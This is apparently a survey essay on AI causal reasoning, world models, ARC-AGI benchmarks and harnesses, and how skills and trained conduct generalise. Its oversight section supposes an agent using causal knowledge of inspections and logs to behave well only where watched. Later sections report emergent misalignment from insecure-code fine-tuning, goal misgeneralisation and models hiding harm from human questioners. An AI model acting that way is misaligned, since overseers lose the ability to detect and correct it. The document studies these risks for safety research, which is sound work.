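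Finding direct causes requires a controlled experiment. Suppose X affects the outcome only by changing W. Changing X alone changes the outcome, so X looks like a direct cause. But if the experimenter holds W fixed while changing X, the outcome doesn't change, which shows that X isn't a direct cause.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, identified exactly the right causes in all 15 systems of the main comparison. The two weakest of the six models did so in 13% and 33% of the systems. Fifteen systems is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 82% would get all of them right about one time in twenty. The systems were also simple, with no hidden variables and only linear, additive effects. A fixed statistical routine solved them in 299 of 300 trials on the same budget, so a perfect score means competent use of a known method. The variables had no real-world meaning, so reciting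 facts about the world could not have helped.

The weaker models failed at an earlier step than the parrots argument suggests. Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of all errors in their study to gathering evidence and the rest to interpreting it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the causes in 14 of 15 systems when given the results of well-controlled experiments. With results from uncontrolled experiments, it got only 9 right because it didn't correct for the poor evidence. When it designed its own experiments, it almost never held the other variables fixed. A budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly by letting it test more candidates. Three other models ran controlled experiments only when given a written five-step procedure, and they then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems.

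Young children seem to have this habit without being taught it. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed in *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), studies children with a box that lights up when certain objects are placed on it. At first her team placed the objects while the children watched, but the children always wanted to try them on the box themselves. This suggests that children are disposed to experiment, but it is little evidence of how well they would do on Liu's systems.

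Other tests show where the newer models still struggle. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies everything a solver needs, so it never tests whether the evidence justifies a causal claim. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes questions that the data cannot settle, where the right answer is to abstain. Each problem has its own invented story, causal graph and data table, and the model can write and run code. On the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. But when estimating the size of effects, Astra had about the same typical error as the open model GLM 5.3.

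Writing down a complete causal model is harder. In Batzoglou (2026)'s *ReplaySCM*, a language model sees the results of interventions on a system of on-off variables. Without using tools, it has to write rules that reproduce the system's behaviour, including under interventions it has not seen. When the problem did not reveal the order of the variables, GPT-5.4 identified most of the individual causal links, with an F1 of 0.89, but got the whole set right only 28% of the time. Its rules reproduced every result, old and new, in 29% of problems, compared with 54% for an ordinary search program. Nearly correct rules often fail because one wrong link can spoil the predictions for every variable further down the chain.

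Counterfactual questions add a hidden variable that the solver must infer. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) poses them about short computer programs. One program draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If its input x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. The solver is told that the program returned −4 for an input of 10 and asked what it would have returned for 20. It has to work backwards to r = 6, change the input while keeping that r, and run the program forwards to get 120. If r is given, the solver can skip the first step, and the question only tests reasoning about interventions.

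Accuracy was 25 to 40% lower when r was hidden than when it was revealed, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that many earlier "counterfactual" tests hid nothing, so they actually tested intervention. When they trained small models to copy a stronger model's worked solutions, the models improved on familiar program types but mostly failed to transfer the skill to loops and word problems. Training the small models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved their results on all of these, although a 7-billion-weight model still reached an F1 of only 11 on programs with loops.

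These results contradict the strong version of the parrots argument, that language models can only recite causal facts. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which models may well have learned their causal methods from statistics textbooks and other people's experiments, and some apply a method only when told to. But people learn methods from textbooks too, and a large part of causal reasoning is using a method correctly on a system nobody has described before. On small, fully visible systems, the best 2026 models seem nearly as good as a competent analyst. They have been tested much less on problems with hidden causes, messy measurements or experiments that take months.

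### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A correct answer also doesn't show what kind of internal model produced it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced valid routes almost every time. The researchers then checked whether the networks had learned the street map.

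Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks had a coherent map. Two cars at the same junction with the same destination have the same legal routes ahead, whichever roads they took to get there. A network with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations for both, and different continuations for cars at different junctions. The networks often failed both checks. The map that the researchers drew from a network's routes contained streets that don't exist, some of them passing over other streets at impossible angles. Because of this flaw, performance fell sharply when the researchers forced occasional detours. Networks trained on random wandering coped better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because they had seen more of the unusual situations that a detour creates.

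*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation. The law explains such orbits with one formula, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output forces, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned many local rules for continuing an orbit.

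These small networks were trained only on routes or orbits, whereas a frontier model has been trained on text about Newton's law and can state the law and write a program that applies it. Still, a network of any size can predict familiar cases accurately while its underlying model is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues extended the orbit test to several large language models from 2025, giving them a few force values in the prompt and asking for the rest. The formulas fitted to those answers weren't Newton's either. That result concerns whether the models recognised that a law they had learned applied, which is a different failure from never having learned it.

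The taxi study also fits the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which show that an agent must have an accurate model if it copes with enough changes or long enough goals. The taxi network did not cope with detours, so the theorems do not imply that it had a good map. Performance under disruption is thus a much better test of what a system has learned than performance on ordinary cases.

### What causal models do for oversight

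Better causal models could make AI systems easier to predict. Dhanya Sridhar, a machine-learning researcher also interviewed by Sandusky, describes causal relationships as those that stay stable while other parts of a system change. She argues that an AI system that relied on them would be less affected by irrelevant details, and so easier to trust in sensitive uses and harder for hostile users to exploit. By contrast, nobody looking at the taxi network's ordinary routes would have foreseen how badly it handled a detour.

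Overseers would gain more from extracting the agent's model of the world, as Richens and colleagues suggest, because it would show what the agent expects in untested conditions. ReplaySCM hints at a practical way to do this, by having a model write its causal beliefs as a program that anyone can run. But the program a system writes on request may not match whatever drives its behaviour, and none of these benchmarks tests whether it does.

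An agent can also use causal knowledge against its overseers, because they are part of its environment. It can work out that a failed inspection leads to retraining, that inspectors read certain logs, and that some actions leave no trace in those logs. If its goals differ from its developers' goals, it then has a reason to behave well where inspectors look, and it can tell where that is. An agent without a causal model might pursue the same bad goal and get caught. Better causal understanding therefore makes an agent's competence more predictable but makes tests of its intentions less reliable, and which effect matters more depends heavily on the agent's goals.

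### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes building AI that understands cause and effect but doesn't pursue goals in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions.

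The system would not commit to its favourite theory. It would weigh every theory by how probable the data make it, so that

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory), summed over the theories

Suppose one theory has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.01% chance that an action causes harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 10% and implies a 30% chance. Using only the more probable theory gives a risk of 0.01%, but weighting both theories by their probabilities gives about 3%. Bengio and colleagues want to use such estimates as a guardrail that would block an ordinary AI agent's proposed action if the estimated risk exceeded a threshold. They also expect the system to speed up science by proposing explanations and useful experiments.

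Several objections to the Scientist AI proposal predate it. Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only advise will lose out to systems that act, because acting is worth more to customers and because choosing one's own data and experiments is a better way to learn. Liu and colleagues' results give the claim about learning some support, since most errors in their study came from choosing the wrong experiments. Two points weaken that claim: Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn good experimental strategy by imitation, and people could carry out the experiments that a Scientist AI recommends. The commercial argument is harder to answer, and Bengio and colleagues partly concede it, since they designed their guardrail on the assumption that agents will exist.

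A second worry is that a system without goals can still produce goal-directed output. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that an accurate predictor of text may output what it predicts a dangerous AI system would write. Someone could also build an agent out of a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then taking that action. Bengio and colleagues accept that preventing this kind of misuse requires safeguards outside the system.

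The guardrail also depends on the theories containing something that corresponds to "harm" as people understand it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a network could predict events very well using its own concepts, yet learn to answer questions by giving whatever answer a human observer would believe. It would then report no harm whenever the harm was well hidden. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by training the system to find explanations built from statements about the world. The orbit network is a reason for caution, because it predicted well but its answers about force did not amount to an explanation. Nobody has yet shown that the approach works at the scale of a frontier model.

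## Performance on tasks unlike the training data

The taxi network in the study by Vafa and colleagues gave valid routes almost every time, until the researchers forced it to take detours. That drop is a failure to generalise, and it can be expressed as a number. Let P be the distribution that the training cases came from, Q the distribution of cases the network meets later, and ℓ its error on one case, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The generalisation gap under distribution shift is

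gap = E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]

or the expected error on the shifted cases minus the expected error on training-like ones. A network that gets 30% of the shifted cases wrong and 5% of the training-like cases wrong has a gap of 0.25. The training-like cases must be fresh ones, because a network may simply have memorised its training examples.

The gap between error rates on familiar and shifted cases can be misleading, because a network that fails at everything has a gap of zero. Shifted cases are also often harder for people, so a large gap points to a weakness of AI systems only if people's errors rise less over the same change.

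### Four kinds of shift

A network trained to add pairs of numbers with up to five digits could be tested on several kinds of unfamiliar problem. A tester could give it new inputs, such as the same sums written out in words. If the network has separately learned to multiply, the tester could ask for a new combination of known parts, such as 3 × 4 + 5. The problems could also be longer, with fifty digits instead of five. For a new kind of task, the tester could invent an operation, show the network three examples and ask it to solve a fourth.

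Results on longer problems are easy to misread. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 dispute over puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. Shojaee and colleagues reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain complexity. But a stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Lawsen replied that the models had run out of room to write down the moves, which is a different problem from not knowing the method.

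Whether a task is new also depends on what was in the training data, which companies mostly keep secret. Outsiders therefore have to build tests that they have good reason to think no model has seen.

### Equal scores, different networks

Many different networks can fit the same training data and score equally well on fresh cases from P, yet disagree about cases from Q. Researchers call this underspecification. Suppose that every training picture of a cow shows grass, and no other picture does. Let x₁ be 1 if the animal has a cow's shape and x₂ be 1 if there is grass, and let the network compute

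score = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

In training, x₁ always equals x₂, so the score is right for every value of a. For a cow on a beach, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so the score is a. A network with a = 0.9 labels the animal correctly and one with a = 0.1 doesn't, even though both give the same outputs on any test drawn from P.

A model's performance on unfamiliar data may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set its initial weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compared image classifiers that differed only in these numbers. The classifiers scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on blurred and otherwise corrupted images. More pictures of the ordinary kind don't resolve this problem, just as more observations don't settle the effect of an intervention.

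### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The best-known tests that use unfamiliar kinds of task are the ARC-AGI series, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to another grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every enclosed area with the colour of the dot beside it. Solvers need only basic concepts such as objects and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should not help.

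*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reports that most approaches scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. In that year's competition, test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each test task, reached 53.5%. Reasoning models then became the leading approach, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but combines several rules in each puzzle. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in May 2025, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports.

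*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, with between two and ten people trying each one. This shows that the puzzles are solvable, but not that a typical person would solve them all. More usefully, Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which produces the series, doubts that the rise in scores reflects general skill alone. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that a company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the model's solutions with a program, and train on the ones that pass. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by ARC's number code, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

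### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has a handful of buttons. In some games, the player can also click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation designed the private ones to have different and harder mechanics. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games.

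The score compares the model's number of actions with a person's. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the score for that level is (h/a)², up to 115%. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

To set the baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten people tried each game once. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, and it based each level's baseline on the median result among the players who completed that level. A forum post by momom2 objects that this method guarantees high human scores. The objection is fair when applied to the slogan "100% solvable by humans". The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*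 add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%, and these were the easier, public games.

However, the first scores were low because models failed to finish most levels, not because of the scoring method. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions, so a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, but the best model at release scored 0.50%.

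| Model | Date | Score on the private games, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

### What the harness changes

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games on the same day, using different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model a description of the screen, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and controls how much the model can see of its own past.

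OpenAI had drawn attention to this last function in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still read its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

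ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed before each move. With the Provider Adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

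Neither harness contains any knowledge of the games. The 37-point difference therefore mostly measures how much Astra's score drops when it cannot keep its working, and the adapter result shows that Astra could figure out the unfamiliar rules. The Standard result is still useful for comparing companies on equal terms, and it tests whether a model can choose what to write down. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those figures come from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the same harness, the score rises from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

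Some harnesses contain knowledge of the test. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%. On a further game, the model scored 0% both with and without the harness. Much of the skill in such a result comes from the people who wrote the software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark.

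The form of the input may matter as much as memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of one game, with the screen presented in several forms. The model finished in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, but used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when given a table of numbers. This was a single trial on one level, so it is only weak evidence against the foundation's view that perception was not holding models back.

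### Targeted training or general skill

ARC-AGI-3's private games make it unlikely that models remembered solutions, but models could still have trained on similar games. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and the company has not explained the jump in the model's score. The Decoder describes how Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, with rewards for exploring, finding rules and recovering from mistakes, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

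Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Witness, provides a partial check. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly across Witness, though by less than on ARC-AGI-3.

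Astra's play is harder to explain by practice alone. It wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should follow. With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Even a model that had seen similar games would have to work out the rules of each new one, and Astra did this with less trial and error than most successful human players. Most likely, developers did train for this sort of task, at least indirectly, and the training produced a skill that carries over to new games of the same general type. ARC Prize claims "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not general intelligence, because its games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal.

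### Altering familiar problems

An easier way to test generalisation is to change a problem that models already solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell by up to 65% when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. For example, a problem might ask how many loaves a baker made in total if he made 40 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's loaves were smaller than usual. Models often subtracted irrelevant numbers like the five.

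Those models were from 2024, and the strongest lost far less accuracy than the weakest. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder material, editing competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Part of such a drop can come from the edited problems being harder, so not all of it is evidence of memorisation.

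Problems written after a model's training avoid this difficulty. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where Google's Gemini Deep Think worked on new problems in ordinary language within the human time limit. It scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal result that the organisers certified. In programming, however, models shown only the description of a bug can name the faulty file much more often for projects in the popular SWE-bench test than for other projects, which suggests that they have memorised parts of the SWE-bench projects. Memorisation thus inflates some scores, but the olympiad result shows that it cannot account for all of the progress in mathematics.

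### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of that progress came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model learns nothing this way from a problem it never solves, which raises the question of whether the training creates new abilities or only makes the model use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tackled this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

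pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 95% and zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 47.5%. With 200 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both, averaging about 99%, while the trained model solves only the first, averaging 50%.

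Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k grew. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly improved existing abilities, and had even narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

One reply is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead at every k tested. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the programming results, because randomly guessed code rarely passes the tests.

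*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier experiments stopped too soon. After longer training on more varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. This is evidence against a fixed ceiling for at least some tasks. Sharpening can also lead to new abilities indirectly, since a model that becomes reliable at each of ten steps can complete a ten-step problem it would almost never have finished before. These experiments used much smaller models than today's frontier systems, and they don't show how far the effect would extend with much more training.

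### From code and mathematics to other work

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much training in mathematics improves performance in other fields. They evaluated more than 20 open models, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other fields. They then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also got better at other tasks, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Vashishtha and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small models on counterfactuals.

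AI companies are betting on this kind of transfer, as Dwarkesh Patel describes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). They hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to plan and recover from mistakes, which models could then use in business or politics. Patel doubts it, and his best evidence is the slow progress of computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and applications. It is easy to check whether an order went through, yet models improved at computer use more slowly than at coding. If coding had taught a fully general skill, computer use should have needed little practice of its own. Patel blames the difficulty of building environments in which thousands of copies can practise. But he also mentions that pretraining contains little good visual data, so weak transfer may not fully explain the slow progress.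 Computer use has since improved, with OpenAI reporting 72.6% for Astra on the OSWorld 2.0 test, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Partial transfer produces a jagged frontier, in which a system does very well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) introduced the phrase in a study of management consultants. GPT-4 helped the consultants with most tasks, but on one task chosen to be beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who did not.

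AI capabilities are still uneven in 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both score 53 on a composite index of many tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Yet Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports hallucination rates from the same testing company of 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. Robots are further behind and succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited by Margondai and colleagues.

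The unevenness has a second cause besides the lack of automatic checks for many tasks. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, reasoning models also need pretraining that covered the subject, so their strengths depend on their training rather than on how hard people find a task. The later rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is compatible with this, since a program can check whether a player has won a game. Human reasoning is also bound by knowledge of a subject, contrary to the paper's claim. A chess master's judgement doesn't transfer to medicine, for example, though people do seem to need much less practice than models in a new field.

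### Predicting abilities from test scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, with the official harness, one scored 7.8% and the other 30.2%. Their ARC-AGI-2 scores did not predict this gap, although both tests come from the same organisation and are meant to measure the same ability. A score on familiar tasks is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones, and it gets weaker as the tasks become less alike.

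Low scores are an equally poor guide. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*), and Astra passed 60% within the same year. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win. Instead, models tended either to miss a game's rules entirely or to find them and then play about as efficiently as a person. Scores can therefore jump, because a small improvement in finding rules turns many complete failures into complete successes.

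The harness results are probably the most important for safety testing. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score without changing its weights, using settings that any of its customers could switch on. An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities with a poor harness may therefore certify that a model lacks abilities its users could bring out the same day. Testing with the best harness generally available, on several tasks that the developer has not seen, reduces this risk. These tests provide little evidence about whether the model will use an ability as its developers intended, because aims and behaviour may carry over to new situations differently from skills.

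## How trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers can train an AI system's conduct on only a small sample of the situations it will face. They might reward it for refusing several thousand dangerous requests and for asking permission before a few hundred kinds of risky action, then rely on it to show the same caution in situations it wasn't trained on. People's control over a released system therefore depends on how its conduct generalises, as well as how its skills do.

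Conduct and skills can generalise differently. A delivery robot that meets snow for the first time might skid to a halt, which is a loss of ability under distribution shift. It might instead drive competently through the snow to the wrong address. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues an aim that its developers did not reward. They argue this may be the more dangerous failure, because an agent that has lost its skills can only cause accidents, while a skilled agent can use all its abilities to pursue the wrong aim.

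### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end, and it became good at reaching the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

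This failure is hard to see in the raw success rate, because an agent running to the end often hits the coin by accident. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), with 100,000 training levels, the trained agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

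The training reward could not have prevented the mistake, because going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same 10 points in every training level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped. The reward itself was correct, whereas people rewarded OpenAI's robot hand for movements that only looked like a grasp.

The two rules earn different rewards only if some training levels separate them. Suppose a fraction ε of the levels have a randomly placed coin, and an agent running to the end hits such a coin with probability b. An agent that always gets the coin then earns, on average,

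10 × ε × (1 − b)

more points per level. With ε = 2% and b = 0.5, the advantage is 0.1 points, or 1% of the maximum score. Yet Langosco and colleagues found that random coins in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), it was enough to spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, after which the agent found coins anywhere.

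Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner. It kept relying on location until the researchers let the cheese appear across a fairly large region.

### What decides between tied rules

When the reward doesn't favour either rule, which one the network learns depends on the training's inductive bias, the preferences built into the network's design and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour aims that are simpler than the intended one, or that give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it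 still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

Sometimes the training doesn't make clear what the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which left open whether the colour or the shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

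Looking inside an agent can also lead to wrong predictions about its behaviour. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which learned to choose moves with the critic's help. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials. Someone examining only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

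### Emergent misalignment

A flaw that a language model learns in one subject can carry over to others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by training them further on a smaller data set in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

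Later work suggests the effect is real but far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only 2, both with more than 200 billion weights. Larger models tended to show it more strongly (correlation 0.67), though 12 models is a small sample.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly fine-tuned models towards misaligned behaviour and back. They reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Controlling for response length also removed most of the rapid recovery from misalignment that earlier studies had reported after a little training on good examples.

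### Why a narrow flaw spreads

One explanation is that a pretrained network has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning on insecure code makes it act more like a malicious one. As a simplified example, suppose the network initially gives a malicious writer a weight of 1% and an ordinary writer 99%. The malicious writer would supply insecure code 90% of the time, and the ordinary writer would do so by mistake 5% of the time. If the network reweighted the writers by how well they predicted the examples, one insecure answer would raise the malicious writer's weight to about 15%, and a second would raise it to about 77%. But if the user had asked for insecure code for a class, an ordinary writer would supply it too, so the weights would barely change, which would explain the result of the control experiment.

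Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of an evil persona. The original model represents each fine-tuning example internally as a long list of numbers. They averaged these lists and measured how far each test question's representation lay from the average. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer questions. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, where −1 would mean that a closer question always got a more harmful answer. A change of character should affect a model's answers more evenly, so this pattern suggests that the harmful behaviour spreads according to how closely a question resembles the training data.

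Researchers also disagree about whether misaligned models share an internal mechanism. Earlier studies had found that separately fine-tuned models have similar "misalignment directions", which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that go with harmful answers. Li and colleagues found no general direction that carried over between models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested individual attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens, by inserting their outputs from fine-tuned models into the original model. Three of the five most influential head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because the same heads could carry different information in different models.

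### Remedies, and how long they last

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned their intended task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Customers who fine-tune a company's model over the internet often can't choose a version from earlier in training, but they can make each training step smaller. Smaller steps removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

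A more targeted remedy is to identify the internal features that control the misaligned behaviour and penalise the network for strengthening them. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tested this in six subject areas and found that it reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task. But the misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently because other features or layers came to serve the same purpose.

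Both remedies require someone to know what to look for. Emergent misalignment is fairly easy to notice because it affects answers to ordinary questions. The same checks would miss a flaw that appeared only in rare circumstances, like the CoinRun agent's, which didn't show until someone moved the coin.

### Better generalisation cuts both ways

A network that generalised better might need only a few hundred examples to learn to stay within its assigned task, even when using tools that did not exist during its training. The same network might also learn from a few badly graded examples that finishing a task matters more than having permission, and apply that just as widely. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that emergent misalignment gives bad actors an easy way to corrupt a whole model, but that understanding it might help developers train safety features that generalise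 well.

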